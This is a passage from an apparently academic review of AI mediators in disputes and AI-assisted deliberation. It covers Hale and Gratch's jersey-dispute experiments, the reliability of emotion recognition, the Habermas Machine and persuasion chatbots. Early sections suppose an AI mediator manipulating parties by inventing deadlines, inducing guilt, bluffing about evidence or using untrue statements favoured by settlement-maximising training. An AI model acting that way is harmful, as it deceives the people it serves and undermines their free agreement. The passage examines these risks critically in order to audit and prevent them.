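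One could judge an AI mediator by its designers' aim instead of its own intention. Hale and Gratch told their mediator to let the parties resolve the dispute on their own if possible, to be "neutral", and to guide them to a "voluntary agreement". These instructions do not call for guilt or false deadlines. If the system invented a deadline anyway, a test based only on the designers' aim would not count it as manipulation. Klenk describes a similar case in which a website owner lets software test several designs and automatically adopt the one that sells most. The winning design may be a dark pattern, although the owner never meant to trick anyone. It is better to ask whether the designers took steps to prevent such results, for instance by forbidding false statements and checking the logs.

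Designers also create incentives, sometimes for human mediators. In Hale and Gratch's experiment, human mediators earned a bonus of $1.50 to $3.00 if the parties agreed and none if either walked out. The bonus rose with how much of the available joint gains the parties realised, which encouraged good deals. It also gave a mediator facing a walkout a reason to say anything that would keep the seller in the chat.

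Another substitute is the training objective, meaning what the system was rewarded for in training. If an operator trains a mediator to maximise settlements, training will favour sentences that produce settlements, whether or not they are true. Klenk's account can cover this case because it can be applied to what something is for instead of what anyone intended. A "watch next video" button, for example, is there to keep people watching.

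But the objective is evidence about the system, not about any single message. For a mediator trained on settlements, a clear explanation of the other side's offer might turn out to work best. Hale and Gratch also used general-purpose OpenAI models with written instructions, so we can learn little from the models' training about why one of them sent a particular message to a seller. Klenk warns that judging systems in this general way could count all generative AI as manipulative by definition, which would be useless to anyone trying to build a better system.

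The pattern of outputs is more informative than a single sentence, since "you promised to give it to me!" can be a guilt trip or a fair reminder. Klenk proposes comparing what the system wrote with what it would have written if its aim had been to reveal reasons. With software, someone can carry out part of this comparison by replaying the chat up to the sentence about the nephew, removing the buyer's demand for a refund, and seeing whether the mediator still mentions the nephew. If he comes up mostly when a demand is pending, the mediator is probably using him to get concessions.

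An auditor would have to repeat this many times, because models like Hale and Gratch's can give different answers to the same chat. Someone also has to decide what a mediator trying to reveal reasons would have said, and a difference might only show that the system is clumsy. Still, the auditor would be examining what the seller actually read. The designers' precautions matter more for deciding whom to blame.

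Nobody has published such an audit of the jersey mediator. Hale and Gratch report message types such as active listening, clarification and suggested trade-offs, but these categories don't distinguish true statements from false ones or show whether sympathy came just before an offer. Sellers expressed less negative emotion after the AI mediator's messages, but some of those messages may have been manipulative.

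### Truth, fit, openness and equal treatment

The philosopher Anne Barnhill argues that people working on practical cases often don't need to agree on a definition. They can identify the feature that makes an influence look manipulative and ask whether influence of that kind is a problem. For an AI mediator, four questions survive the disagreements:

- Truth: is everything the mediator says true as far as it knows, including what it says about itself?
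- Fit: do the known facts support the feeling it is trying to produce or reduce?
- Openness: could it explain to the party what it is doing and why, without the party feeling tricked?
- Equal treatment: would it do the same for the other party in the same position?

The accounts of manipulation provide the questions about truth, fit and openness, but not the one about equal treatment. They mostly consider one influencer and one target, whereas a mediator has two parties. Patricia Greenspan suggests that wrongful manipulation violates the terms of a particular relationship. Equal treatment is one of the terms on which parties accept a mediator, though not a salesperson.

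These tests can conflict, because a lie can produce a fitting feeling. When they do, truth should take priority over fit. Suppose the seller secretly changed the page, and the mediator bluffs that it has a saved copy of the original. The seller feels guilty and deserves to. But a mediator that has to bluff doesn't know that the guilt is deserved, because if it had good evidence, it could show that instead.

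Fit can also seem to conflict with equal treatment. If someone finds a real copy that names Bryant, the seller has reason to feel guilty and the buyer doesn't. Showing it to both parties will change their feelings in very different ways. The mediator still treats them equally if it would have shown them a copy that helped the seller just as readily.

Being open about trying to influence a party's emotions may weaken a feeling that is warranted. "I'm telling you about the nephew because it may make you more sympathetic" is honest, but some sellers will become suspicious and feel less sympathy than the illness warrants. Confidentiality also takes priority over openness. If the buyer refuses to let the mediator mention the nephew, the mediator can't explain why the refund matters so much. It might truthfully hint that "there is more to this than you know", but that leaves the seller to imagine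 the rest, with nothing to check.

In many disputes like this one, nobody will have a saved copy. The mediator can still tell the truth, explain what it is doing and treat the parties alike, but it has no basis for deciding whether the seller should feel guilty or how angry either party should be.

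## Can AI mediators change emotions in disputes?

An AI mediator may be able to tell how angry the seller is, even if it can't tell how much anger is justified. It needs to know the seller's actual anger before it can calm them, and researchers need to know it to find out whether the calming worked. In the main experiment on the jersey dispute, one language model writes to the parties and another scores the emotion in each message, so the results depend on how accurate those scores are.

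### Reading emotion from faces, voices and text

Programs that recognise emotion usually learn from examples that people have labelled. Face-reading software measures facial muscle movements, speech software uses the sound of the voice and sometimes a transcript, and text software uses only the words.

Face-reading software is least reliable for the emotions that matter most in a dispute. *Measuring dynamic emotional experiences in response to media stimuli*, a review of measurement methods, reports that the software recognises happiness best and does worse on anger, fear and sadness, especially when the expressions aren't posed. In *Faking It Isn’t Making It*, Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025) warn against treating a facial expression as a direct readout of a feeling, and point out that researchers have traditionally used posed faces. People posing a scowl aren't angry, so labelling their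 faces "angry" shows only that a program can recognise a scowl.

Emotions are also hard to recognize from voices outside the laboratory. The best system in *Lessons Learnt* (2025) correctly identified which of eight emotions was present in about 60% of natural speech clips. Its F1 score, averaged across the emotions, was only about 0.36 (1 means no misses and no false alarms), so it must have done much worse on the rarer emotions. In *Benchmarking Open-Source Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Mandarin Spine Clinic Consultations* (2026), researchers classed 58.5% of the speech as neutral. A program that labelled everything neutral would look fairly accurate but would never detect a frightened patient. The programs tested also did poorly on the less common emotions.

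Current language models agree with each other fairly well about which emotion a text expresses. In *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (2026), pairs of models from mid-2026 gave the same emotion label to 65% to 70% of the messages that people wrote in emotional-support chats, and agreed 79% to 88% of the time on whether the emotion was positive or negative. But models can agree and still be wrong. *Exposing Weaknesses in Emotion Recognition in Conversations* (2026) compared eight models with human labels and counted an answer as a match if any annotator had chosen it. Even then, more than 80% of the matches were on neutral or positive emotions, and the models repeatedly mistook fear and disgust for more common emotions.

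Human labels can be wrong too, because an observer doesn't know what the writer felt. In the experiment behind *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), 179 people contacted what they believed was a customer-service chatbot, though students were typing the replies. The participants later labelled the emotions in their own messages from one chat, and observers labelled the same messages. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.61 among trained observers but only 0.21 between observers and writers. When a message was labelled as fear, usually only the writer had given it that label.

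*AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models' guesses about people's moods against the people's own reports. Eleven participants held 200 conversations with chatbots and tagged their mood changes from a list of 20 words. The guesses had F1 scores between 0.11 and 0.14. With credit for near misses, such as "nervous" for "jittery", the best model scored 0.28. Human mediators have the same trouble. Kalter and colleagues found that Dutch mediators could hardly tell what subordinates were feeling.

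An AI mediator can probably tell when a seller sounds furious, but it is much less likely to notice that a polite buyer is afraid.

### Scoring a dispute message by message

Much of the earlier research on emotion in negotiation relied on counting words from lists of emotional terms. In 2023 Chawla and colleagues proposed "emotion-aware agents" for negotiation and used a more capable tool, Google's T5 language model, which other researchers had adapted to label tweets by emotion. The anger it detected explained only about 5% of the variation in how satisfied people were with their deals. Murawski and colleagues worked on training instead, with software that let family caregivers rehearse disputes with insurance companies.

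T5 classified each message by itself and had to assign it an emotion. It labelled "I have proof, and you're not willing to look at it" as joy. Rakshit and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, instead. They gave it each message along with the conversation so far and a few examples they had labelled by hand. GPT-4o then scored the message for joy, anger, fear, surprise, compassion, sadness and neutral, with the scores adding up to 1.

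Hale and Gratch used the same approach with a later model, GPT-4.1. The model scored a seller's message, "NO REFUND ALL SALES ARE FINAL PERIOD", 0.9 for anger and 0.1 for neutral. It scored a message in which a seller promised to remove the review and apologised for any stress 1.0 for compassion.

Because the scores always add up to 1, the anger score measures what share of a message is angry. A furious message that also discusses return postage could score lower for anger than a short, irritated one. The scale also mixes emotion with bargaining, because an apology counts as compassion but is one of the four things the parties are negotiating over. A seller who grudgingly apologises to get the buyer's review removed may score the same as one who has warmed to the buyer.

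Even so, the scores are related to how the participants said they felt. Rakshit and colleagues averaged GPT-4o's anger scores over each dispute and found a correlation of 0.54 with the frustration that the two sides reported afterwards. The correlation for T5's scores was 0.29.

### Anger and compassion without a mediator

Rakshit and colleagues then used the scores to predict how participants felt about the outcome, the fairness of the process, the relationship and themselves. The scores explained about 27% of the variation on average, and almost half for buyers' feelings about the process and the relationship. Chawla and colleagues found only 5% in ordinary negotiations, and Rakshit and colleagues think emotion matters more in disputes. Part of the improvement came from the better model, since T5's labels for the same disputes explained only 11%.

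The scores also show the conflict spiral that Pruitt described. Buyers began angrier than sellers whether or not the talks later succeeded. In disputes that ended in a walkout, sellers responded with anger almost immediately, and both sides became angrier. In disputes that ended in agreement, sellers stayed calm and the buyers' anger faded. These sellers also showed more compassion at the start, and buyers returned it.

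This suggests that a mediator should act early, before the seller's second or third message. But it doesn't show that calming the seller would have saved the failed talks. A seller who never meant to give a refund may write angrily and also refuse every offer. If a mediator made this seller's messages politer, the buyer might still not get a refund.

### Deciding when to step in

Before anyone used an AI mediator in a live jersey dispute, Hale and colleagues tested whether a language model could identify when a mediator was needed. They had GPT-4 read 1,782 finished disputes one exchange at a time and rate the need for a mediator at each point from one to ten. The ratings averaged 5.5 in disputes that ended in a walkout and 3.2 in those that ended in agreement, and they were higher when participants reported more frustration. But the averages cover whole disputes, including late messages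 in which someone may already have been threatening to leave, so they don't show that the model can predict a conflict before it is obvious.

To test the model's messages, Hale and colleagues collected messages from novice human mediators who read the same kind of transcripts. They then showed each of 106 online raters one dispute with two interventions, one from the model and one from a human, without saying which was which. Seventy-one raters chose the model's intervention and 35 chose the human's. The raters also thought the model had intervened at a better point. However, they were bystanders, and a message they liked may still irritate an angry seller.

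Hale and colleagues next ran 98 live disputes between two people, with a novice human mediator in the chat. The mediators achieved little. Disputes ended in agreement 81% of the time when the mediator spoke at least once and 77% of the time when the mediator stayed silent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The mediators rated their own performance higher than the parties did.

The more interesting result came from comparing these mediators with GPT-4o. Hale and colleagues removed the human's messages from each transcript and had the model decide where it would have stepped in. They wrote both sets of decisions as rows of ones and zeros, with a one after each message that prompted an intervention, and measured the distance between the rows:

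D = Σᵢ | Σⱼ≤ᵢ (Xⱼ − Yⱼ) |

Here X is the human's row and Y is the model's. If the human intervened once, after the third message, and the model would have intervened after the fourth, the distance is 1. If the model would have intervened after the sixth instead, the distance is 3.

Walkouts ended 29% of the disputes in the half where the human's timing was least like the model's, and 11% in the other half. The underlying statistical test was not significant (p = 0.08), and there is a simpler explanation for the pattern. In a friendly dispute the human and the model may both stay silent, which counts as a perfect match, and friendly disputes tend to end in agreement anyway.

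A second measure avoids this problem. It compares the reasons, such as deadlock or misunderstanding, that the human and the model would have for speaking at the same point, and leaves out disputes in which the human never spoke. Walkouts were less common when the reasons matched more often, and this time the result was significant. This may only mean that the model notices the same things as people with good judgement. Hale and colleagues said that researchers would have to test a model with live parties to find out how well it could mediate.

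### The live experiment

Hale and Gratch ran an experiment of this kind with one human party instead of two. They recruited 164 people in the United States to play the seller and had GPT-4o play every buyer. They used an AI buyer to give the mediator more anger to address, because many human buyers in the earlier disputes never showed any.

Each seller had an AI mediator, a human mediator or no mediator. The 50 human mediators were online workers, not professionals. They had the same instructions as the AI and the same information about what each side wanted. Everyone received $3.50 for taking part, and a seller could earn up to $3 more for a good deal. The buyer and seller took turns writing, and after eight messages either could propose a final deal or leave.

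To measure the effect, Hale and Gratch compared the seller's messages just before and just after each intervention. They added anger, fear and sadness as negative emotion, and compassion and joy as positive emotion. Mediators step in at heated moments, and people often cool down a little anyway, so this comparison alone would overstate a mediator's effect. To account for this, Hale and Gratch also had the monitoring model mark where it would have intervened in the disputes without a mediator, and compared the seller's messages before and after those points.

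| | AI mediator | Human mediator | No mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputes | 55 | 50 | 59 |
| Interventions per dispute | 7.1 | 6.2 | None |
| Seller's negative emotion | Fell from 0.24 to 0.18 | No significant fall | No significant fall |
| Seller's positive emotion | Rose from 0.09 to 0.14 | No significant rise | No significant rise |
| Walkouts | 26 (47%) | 29 (58%) | 32 (54%) |

Negative emotion fell by a quarter after the AI mediator's messages. Judging by the averages for the whole experiment, it fell only from about 0.24 to about 0.23 in the other two groups combined. The change differed significantly between the three groups (p = 0.01), so ordinary cooling off doesn't explain the result.

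The evidence on positive emotion is weaker. Positive emotion rose significantly after the AI's messages, but the rise was not significantly larger than the changes in the other groups (p = 0.11). The two results are also not independent, because the scores for each message add up to 1. A higher compassion score for a seller's message leaves less of the total for anger.

We can conclude very little from the walkout rates, because differences this large would often appear by chance in groups this small (p = 0.53). If an AI mediator really did reduce walkouts from 54% to 47%, a study would need about 800 disputes in each group to have a good chance of detecting it. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the AI mediator prevented walkouts. Walkouts were also far more common than in Rakshit and colleagues' disputes, where both sides were human and 19% ended in a walkout, which suggests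 that the AI buyer was difficult to deal with.

### What calmed the sellers?

The experiment measured sellers' language rather than their feelings. A seller who still thinks the buyer is a crook may use milder language because a third party is watching. Being watched can't be the whole explanation, since sellers with human mediators were also watched and their language didn't improve significantly. But a seller might see more reason to be polite to a mediator who keeps suggesting workable deals.

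To check the model's emotion scores, Hale and Gratch had online workers rate 50 of the sellers' messages by dividing 100 points among the same emotions. The correlation between the model's score and the average human rating was 0.58 for anger, 0.44 for compassion and 0.32 for joy, but close to zero for sadness (0.10) and fear (0.03).

Fear and sadness are two of the three parts of negative emotion. When Hale and Gratch tested the parts separately, fear contributed as much evidence as anger, though neither was significant alone. Half of the strongest evidence therefore comes from the fear score, which had no detectable relation to what people saw in the messages. The check could have missed a real relation, because it used only fifty messages and sellers may rarely have sounded afraid. In the earlier disputes, GPT-4o's fear score did have a correlation of 0.36 with reported frustration, so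 it may have reflected worry or tension that a human reader would have called something else. The AI mediator plausibly made sellers sound less angry, but there is almost no support for the claim that it made them less afraid.

The AI buyer may also have helped calm the seller. When the mediator wrote after one of the seller's messages, the buyer replied before the seller wrote again. If the mediator made the buyer more reasonable, the seller would have had less to be angry about. A human buyer who had ordered a jersey for a dying nephew might have ignored the mediator and kept arguing. Hale and Gratch acknowledge that their results may not apply to disputes between two people.

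The most important alternative explanation is that the AI mediator suggested trade-offs more often, at 38% of its opportunities to speak compared with 7% for the human mediators. A typical AI message also fitted about three of Hale and Gratch's categories, such as listening, clarifying and proposing an action, while a typical human message fitted about one. Nobody can tell from these data whether sellers softened because the mediator acknowledged their complaint or because it proposed a deal they liked.

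*A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* gives some reason to suspect that the terms of a deal affect people's emotions more than sympathy does. Gratitude made up 34.5% of the emotion labels in customers' replies after the operator explained something, but only 11.3% after the operator expressed empathy. The figure after apologies was 23.5%, though anger was also more common after apologies than after empathy. Operators may have saved their sympathy for customers who were already upset, which would skew the comparison. Still, the result fits the common experience of wanting a refund more than a kind word. The operators also had instructions to steer each chat towards a positive, neutral or negative mood, and they reached the intended mood only about half the time.

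Supporters of the three views would judge the AI mediator differently depending on what calmed the sellers. If it was a proposal, the sellers had a reason to calm down that they could examine, and supporters of open influence would have little to object to. Even on the hands-off view, making a better offer doesn't count as trying to manage anyone's feelings. But if it was mostly soothing phrases, the objections to faked sympathy apply. An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving some sellers a mediator that only acknowledges feelings and others a mediator that only suggests terms.

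The comparison with people is also narrow, because it used novices who had to think and type in a live chat. Hale and Gratch say that anyone planning to use such a system in serious professional work should first compare it with trained mediators.

### How much was there to trade?

A mediator can find joint gains only if the parties want different things. Hale and Gratch measure this with a number they call integrative potential. They treat each side's points for the four issues as a vector, a list of numbers with a direction, and compare the directions:

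IP = 1 − (b · s) / (|b| |s|)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the buyer's list b and the seller's list s. If both sides divide their points the same way, the fraction is 1 and the potential is 0. If they care about entirely different issues, the fraction is 0 and the potential is 1.

The buyer's points are 57 for the refund, 14 for the buyer's review, 16 for the seller's review and 13 for the apology. The average seller's are 38.9, 30.3, 15.7 and 15.1, in the same order. Multiplying the two numbers for each issue and adding the products gives about 3,089. Treated as vectors, the two lists have lengths of about 62.2 and 53.9, so the potential is 1 − 3,089 / (62.2 × 53.9), or about 0.08.

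This is close to the bottom of the scale because both sides care most about the refund. Individual sellers varied widely. A seller who put 70 points on getting the buyer's review removed and 10 on each of the other issues would have a potential of about 0.59, and could happily pay a full refund in return for having the review removed.

The AI mediator's advantage over the human mediators grew as the potential rose. This pattern was significant for the sellers' own points (p = 0.04) and just short of significance for both sides' points together (p = 0.056). Since a walkout counts as zero points, a few extra agreements among the high-potential disputes could produce much of the difference. Hale and Gratch left the disputes without a mediator out of this comparison, so it doesn't show whether either kind of mediator was better than none.

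### Rewording messages between couples

The jersey experiments used strangers playing roles, but in *SpeakSoftly*, Chan, Lan and colleagues (2026) worked with couples who often quarrelled by text about their own lives. Their system does the rewriting job instead of speaking to both sides. It checks each message before it goes out and holds back any that contains an insult, accusation or command. A pop-up that only the sender sees then gives advice, and the sender can revise the message or send it unchanged.

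The advice follows Nonviolent Communication, a method developed by the psychologist Marshall Rosenberg. It teaches people to describe what happened, what they feel, what they need and what they would like, without blame. Chan and colleagues compared ordinary chat with three levels of help:

- The Basic Reminder says only that the system has detected verbal aggression.
- The Neutral Guide suggests a new wording in a flat tone. On request, it also explains what each partner may be feeling and needing.
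- The Empathetic Guide offers the same help in a warm tone, and rewards a revised message with a thumbs-up and points.

The 18 couples first discussed moderately sensitive disagreements for 16 minutes under each condition. Chan and colleagues analysed the ratings of 31 people. Participants rated their communication at about 5.7 out of 7 with either guide, compared with 5.0 in ordinary chat. They rated self-reflection and seeing their partner's side at 6.0 with the Empathetic Guide, compared with 5.2 in ordinary chat. The Neutral Guide's advantage on this measure was not significant. The Basic Reminder didn't significantly improve any measure, which suggests that a few seconds' pause does little for people who don't know what to say instead.

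About 70% of the participants called the Empathetic Guide the most effective, but its ratings were never significantly higher than the Neutral Guide's. The Empathetic Guide combined its warm tone with points and thumbs-up signs, which one participant admitted wanting to collect. Participants could see which version they were using and rated themselves afterwards, so some may have given the friendlier version credit for being friendly.

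In the next phase, the couples could use the system for real quarrels over four weeks. Only seven couples finished, too few for Chan and colleagues to run statistical tests. The couples were free to have their most private arguments elsewhere, so the data may not include the worst ones. In this phase, some participants found the Neutral Guide more practical because it was quicker to read. One said of heated arguments, "I may not have the patience to read long texts."

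Chan and colleagues suggest that a future system could offer warm, detailed advice in milder moments and switch to short, plain advice when a quarrel gets heated. It could measure how heated the quarrel is by counting recent insults. That might work for a partner who swears, but a partner who was too upset to answer would send no insults, so the system would probably give that partner its longest messages.

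## Emotions in AI-assisted deliberation

An AI system can help people agree even when nobody has asked it to change how they feel. The evidence comes mostly from AI-assisted deliberation, in which a group discusses a public question and an AI system rewrites messages, summarises views or drafts common statements. In one early experiment, the system drafted statements for groups to endorse, while in another it suggested kinder wordings for people's messages so that their opponents would feel understood. Both experiments used language models that are now several generations old, but later researchers have built on their designs.

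### Drafting a statement for the group

Google DeepMind named its Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that people who deliberate rationally under ideal conditions will come to agree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, ran experiments on it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, who discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. They worked in groups of about five and knew that an algorithm wrote the statements, but they never spoke to each other. Like a mediator who holds only private sessions, the system dealt with each person separately:

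1. Each person spends five minutes writing an opinion and the reasons for it.
2. A language model drafts 16 possible group statements from these opinions.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, based on what that person wrote. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner.
4. The system repeats the last two steps to produce several winners. The participants rank these themselves, and the same voting rule picks the group's initial statement.
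5. Each person privately criticises the initial statement. The system uses the criticisms to draft revised statements, and the participants rank those too.
6. The participants choose between the best initial statement and the best revised one.

The third step is a simulated election, in which the system guesses everyone's vote. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), a later assessment by many of the same researchers, credits this step with most of the system's success in writing statements that people endorse.

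The system is designed to produce a text that people endorse, not to change their emotions. But it may have learned to write soothingly if people tend to rank soothing statements higher. Tessler and colleagues measured positions and endorsement but not moods, so their results can't rule this out.

To compare the system with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly picked one member of each to mediate. These mediators weren't professionals, but they received training and could earn a bonus for each statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the system's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The system's statements were about 20 words longer, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. This comparison covers only first drafts, because nobody wrote criticisms of the statements. In other groups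 that did write criticisms, participants preferred the revised statement to the initial one about two-thirds of the time.

### How far the groups converged

Tessler and colleagues scored each group on a question by subtracting the minority's share of members from the majority's. A group of five that splits three to two scores 20 percentage points, and one that splits four to one scores 60. The average score rose by about eight points after deliberation, roughly what would happen if one person joined the majority in every fifth group. In the first of three large samples, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

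Reading other people's opinions wasn't enough to produce this effect. When 372 other participants read and rated each other's opinions without a group statement, their agreement didn't change. Groups with a human mediator converged in the rounds where they preferred the human's statement, so the effect may come from private mediation in general rather than from the use of AI.

The minority had more influence on the revised statements than its share of the group. Tessler and colleagues used software to place every opinion and statement on a line between "agree" and "disagree", and then calculated how much weight each side's opinions had in the group's statement. The minority made up 29% of a group on average, and its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements and 0.36 in the revised ones, after its members had criticised the first version. But people's own views moved more often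 towards the majority, which grew in about 30% of rounds, while the minority grew in 20% to 26%.

The voting rule does not guarantee the minority this influence. The system uses the Schulze method, which always elects a statement that more than half of the voters rank first, so three people in a group of five can get their favourite whatever the other two think. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) argues for guarantees that hold in every deliberation. One option is a veto rule that lets any part of the group block a share of the possible statements roughly in proportion to its size.

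DeepMind's team repeated the experiment with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, who met online for an hour a week over three weeks. Agreement rose again. Support for reducing the number of people in prison went from 60% to 75%, but views on Brexit didn't change. In a 2026 assessment, Tessler and colleagues say that relatively few studies have tested how well language models work in deliberation, despite much enthusiasm for using them.

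### Rewording chats about guns

Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse*, had people talk to each other directly. In October 2022 they recruited 1,574 Americans and paired people who wanted stricter gun laws with people who didn't. In some of the chats, one partner had an assistant that ran on OpenAI's GPT-3. The assistant held back that person's message at every other turn, whether or not it was rude, and offered three new versions:

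- A restatement repeats the other person's main point, to show that the sender heard it.
- A validating version acknowledges the other person's view, for example "I can see you care a lot about this issue".
- A polite version makes the same point more courteously.

The sender could choose one of these, edit it or send the original. Senders accepted about two-thirds of the 2,742 suggestions.

Partners of senders who had received at least one suggestion rated the conversation about four percentage points higher on questions such as whether they felt heard and understood. They also scored 2.5 points higher on willingness to respect people who disagree with them about guns, and about six points higher if the sender had received all four planned suggestions. Fewer than half the participants were in chats long enough for all four, so the larger figure comes from people who stayed. Nearly three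 months later, Argyle and colleagues found no remaining effect.

Views on gun policy moved slightly in all the chats, but no more with the assistant than without it. Argyle and colleagues find this reassuring, because it suggests that AI can improve a conversation without manipulating people into a particular opinion. But manipulation can also target feelings. The partner felt understood, and that feeling is accurate only if the sender did understand. A sender who typed "you only care about your hobby" and then clicked on a fair summary of the partner's view may have read it carefully or just picked the first option. The rewordings that senders accepted also expressed more agreement than the originals, so some partners may have overestimated how much the two of them agreed.

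There is some evidence that the senders meant their respectful words. They didn't rate the conversation any higher, but their own willingness to respect opponents rose nearly as much as their partners'. Choosing respectful words may have made them more respectful, in which case their partners' feelings were at least partly justified.

This is indirect emotion induction. The assistant never writes to the partner, but its designers chose the three kinds of rewording because research suggests that they make the other person feel understood. The sender approves the words, but the partner may not know that a machine suggested them. The sender can see the influence and refuse it, as the open-influence view requires, while the partner can do neither unless someone tells them about the assistant.

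Chan and colleagues' system for couples works similarly, but only on aggressive messages. GPT-3's suggestions also went to people who were already civil, so they did more than remove abuse.

### Chatbots that argue for the middle

Some newer experiments use AI to change a person's opinion in a private conversation. Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, ran two trials with Americans, excluding anyone who began at the midpoint of a seven-point opinion scale. In the first, 811 people could chat for six minutes with OpenAI's GPT-4o about American support for Ukraine. One version had instructions to persuade people towards the midpoint, which was to keep support at its current level, and the other to make people feel validated without changing their opinions.

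Most people didn't change their answer. On average, though, the persuasive chatbot brought people 0.39 points closer to the midpoint than the validating one did, and the effect was still significant a month later. The persuasive chatbot had less effect on how people felt about their opponents. They said they better understood people with a very different opinion, but they didn't like them any more or think they shared more moral values with them. They also enjoyed the chat less and trusted the chatbot less than people who talked to the validating one.

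The second trial, on immigration, compared GPT-4o with human persuaders, who could earn a $1 bonus, and with a page of text containing the same arguments. People ended up closer to the midpoint in all three groups, and the differences between the groups weren't significant. The page of text did at least as well as the chatbot, even though it couldn't listen or sympathise. But the trial had no untreated group, and because nobody started at the midpoint, some people would have seemed to become more moderate just by answering carelessly the second time.

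Walter also looked for changes in behaviour. After the Ukraine chats, participants could copy a ready-made message to their representative in Congress, but so few did that the trial could hardly have detected a difference. After the immigration trial, participants decided how much of a dollar to give to someone who had started on the opposite side of the issue. None of the three treatments significantly changed the amount, even though people who talked to the AI came to see their opponents as morally more similar to themselves.

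Walter's analysis links changes of opinion to learning something new and trusting the source, but not to enjoying the conversation. This is only a correlation, and people who had already changed their minds may have been more willing to say they had learned something.

### Is agreement the right target?

Political theorists have criticised the Habermas Machine partly by appealing to Habermas. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but worries about what kind of agreement a consensus generator produces. In Volpe's reading, as summarised in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026), Habermas treats consensus as a precondition of the kind of discussion that should guide a deliberation, and doesn't say that a deliberation should aim at it.

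One interpretation is that people who argue seriously must already share something, such as a willingness to change their minds when they hear a better reason. They then argue about what is right, and may or may not agree. A system that searches for a text everyone will endorse can skip the arguing. Suppose one member of a group thinks 16-year-olds should vote because they can work and pay tax, and another thinks they are too easily led. Both might endorse the sentence "Young people deserve a greater say in public life", although neither has answered the other's reason.

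Tessler and colleagues partly anticipated this objection, arguing that a group statement can describe a range of opinions and that people may endorse it because they think the process was fair, even if they still disagree. In their 2026 assessment, they add that common ground can consist of things people accept for the sake of discussion without deeply believing them. A useful statement might say that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another, which gives the group something to vote on or negotiate. Participants can also reject whatever the system proposes.

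This is a good reply for statements that do describe the disagreement. But the system selects statements by predicted endorsement, so it will name a painful disagreement only if it predicts that people would prefer this to a statement that plays the disagreement down. The 2026 assessment warns that optimising for endorsement in very large groups could produce short, bland statements. Zaghouani proposes requiring every statement to include a line about unresolved conflicts of values and letting participants challenge any clause that misrepresents them. So far this is a design, with no results from real groups.

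Another critic, Palomo Hernández (2025), argues in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* that the system oversimplifies deliberation and gives humans a secondary role. HABERMOLT, a newer platform that Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) describe in *HABERMOLT*, reduces the human role further. An AI agent interviews its user and can then join deliberations while the user is away. The agents write opinions, propose statements and rank them, and the users can correct them afterwards.

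Agents don't get angry, but they may not represent their users very well. Low and colleagues found that opinions the agents wrote on their own were more alike than opinions they wrote after interviewing the user on the topic, though there were only 33 of the latter. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Agreement among such agents may partly reflect what language models tend to say about a topic rather than what their users think.

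### Where money and blame are at stake

These experiments suggest that people can agree on a text without a mediator trying to change their feelings, at least when they are discussing public policy with strangers. But the conditions were favourable, because Tessler and colleagues screened out questions that seemed likely to provoke offensive comments, and no participant had cheated or insulted another. In the jersey dispute, by contrast, the buyer and seller are angry with each other, and the seller has to pay any refund the buyer receives.

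The simulated election also works badly with only two voters. If the buyer and seller rank the drafts in opposite orders, every comparison is a tie. The election can eliminate a draft that both consider worse than another, but it can't choose between one that favours the buyer and one that favours the seller. A veto rule would let each party strike out roughly the half of the drafts they like least, leaving something in the middle. But the middle depends on which drafts are in the pool, so the system that writes them would have a lot of influence over the refund.

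People in a dispute also have more reason to misstate what they want. A buyer who would accept $40, for example, might write that nothing less than $75 will do. The Habermas Machine relies on people writing down their real opinions, and Tessler and colleagues say that strategic misstatements could distort the result. They also say it is an open question whether people would take part in good faith if there were real political stakes.

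The system also doesn't check facts. A group discussing policy can add expert testimony, as some citizens' assemblies do. In the jersey dispute, much of the blame depends on what one web page showed on one day. A statement that both parties endorse could still be wrong about this, and the party who was right might endorse it just to end the quarrel.

The method seems better suited to wording a public notice once the parties have settled the refund. The system might propose: "We disagreed about whether this listing promised a particular player's name. We have now resolved the matter." Both parties can accept this while still furious, because it records the disagreement without assigning fault. A seller who cares about the buyer's review would benefit a good deal from a notice that replaced it. A supporter of the hands-off view could accept this help if the parties had a chance to say what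 they were angry about before the system reduced it to two calm sentences.

Suggested rewordings are riskier in a dispute than in a chat about gun policy. A seller who clicks on "I understand why you feel cheated" may only mean to be polite, but the buyer may take it as an admission and hold out for a full refund. A system that adds "I'm sorry" to the seller's message also gives away an apology that the seller could have traded for a concession. The rewording tool should therefore treat apologies and admissions as part of the offer, and suggest them only if the sender has said they want to make one.

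A chatbot that moves both parties towards the middle would have a different fault. Walter chose the midpoint as a neutral target because people disagree about which political position is best. In the jersey dispute, the midpoint is a partial refund, which is reasonable if nobody can prove what the page said. But if a saved copy shows that the page named Bryant, persuading the buyer to accept half would cost them money the seller owes.

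The experiments also give little reason to expect that a party who feels better will offer better terms. A seller could feel that the buyer understands them and still refuse a refund. With Argyle and colleagues' assistant, people felt better understood but kept their views on guns. Walter's persuasive chatbot changed people's views on Ukraine but didn't make them feel any warmer towards their opponents. These were short conversations about politics, though, and a seller may be more willing to compromise over a refund than a voter over gun laws.

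## Do changed emotions lead to better agreements?

Suppose an AI mediator calms the seller in the jersey dispute, and the seller then agrees to refund the full $75 if both sides withdraw their reviews. The deal is worth about 73 points to the buyer and 30 to an average seller by the weights in Hale and Gratch's experiment. If each had also apologised, the deal would have been worth about 86 and 45, so they missed an easy improvement. A week later the seller might reread the listing, see that it never named a player, and wish they had refused.

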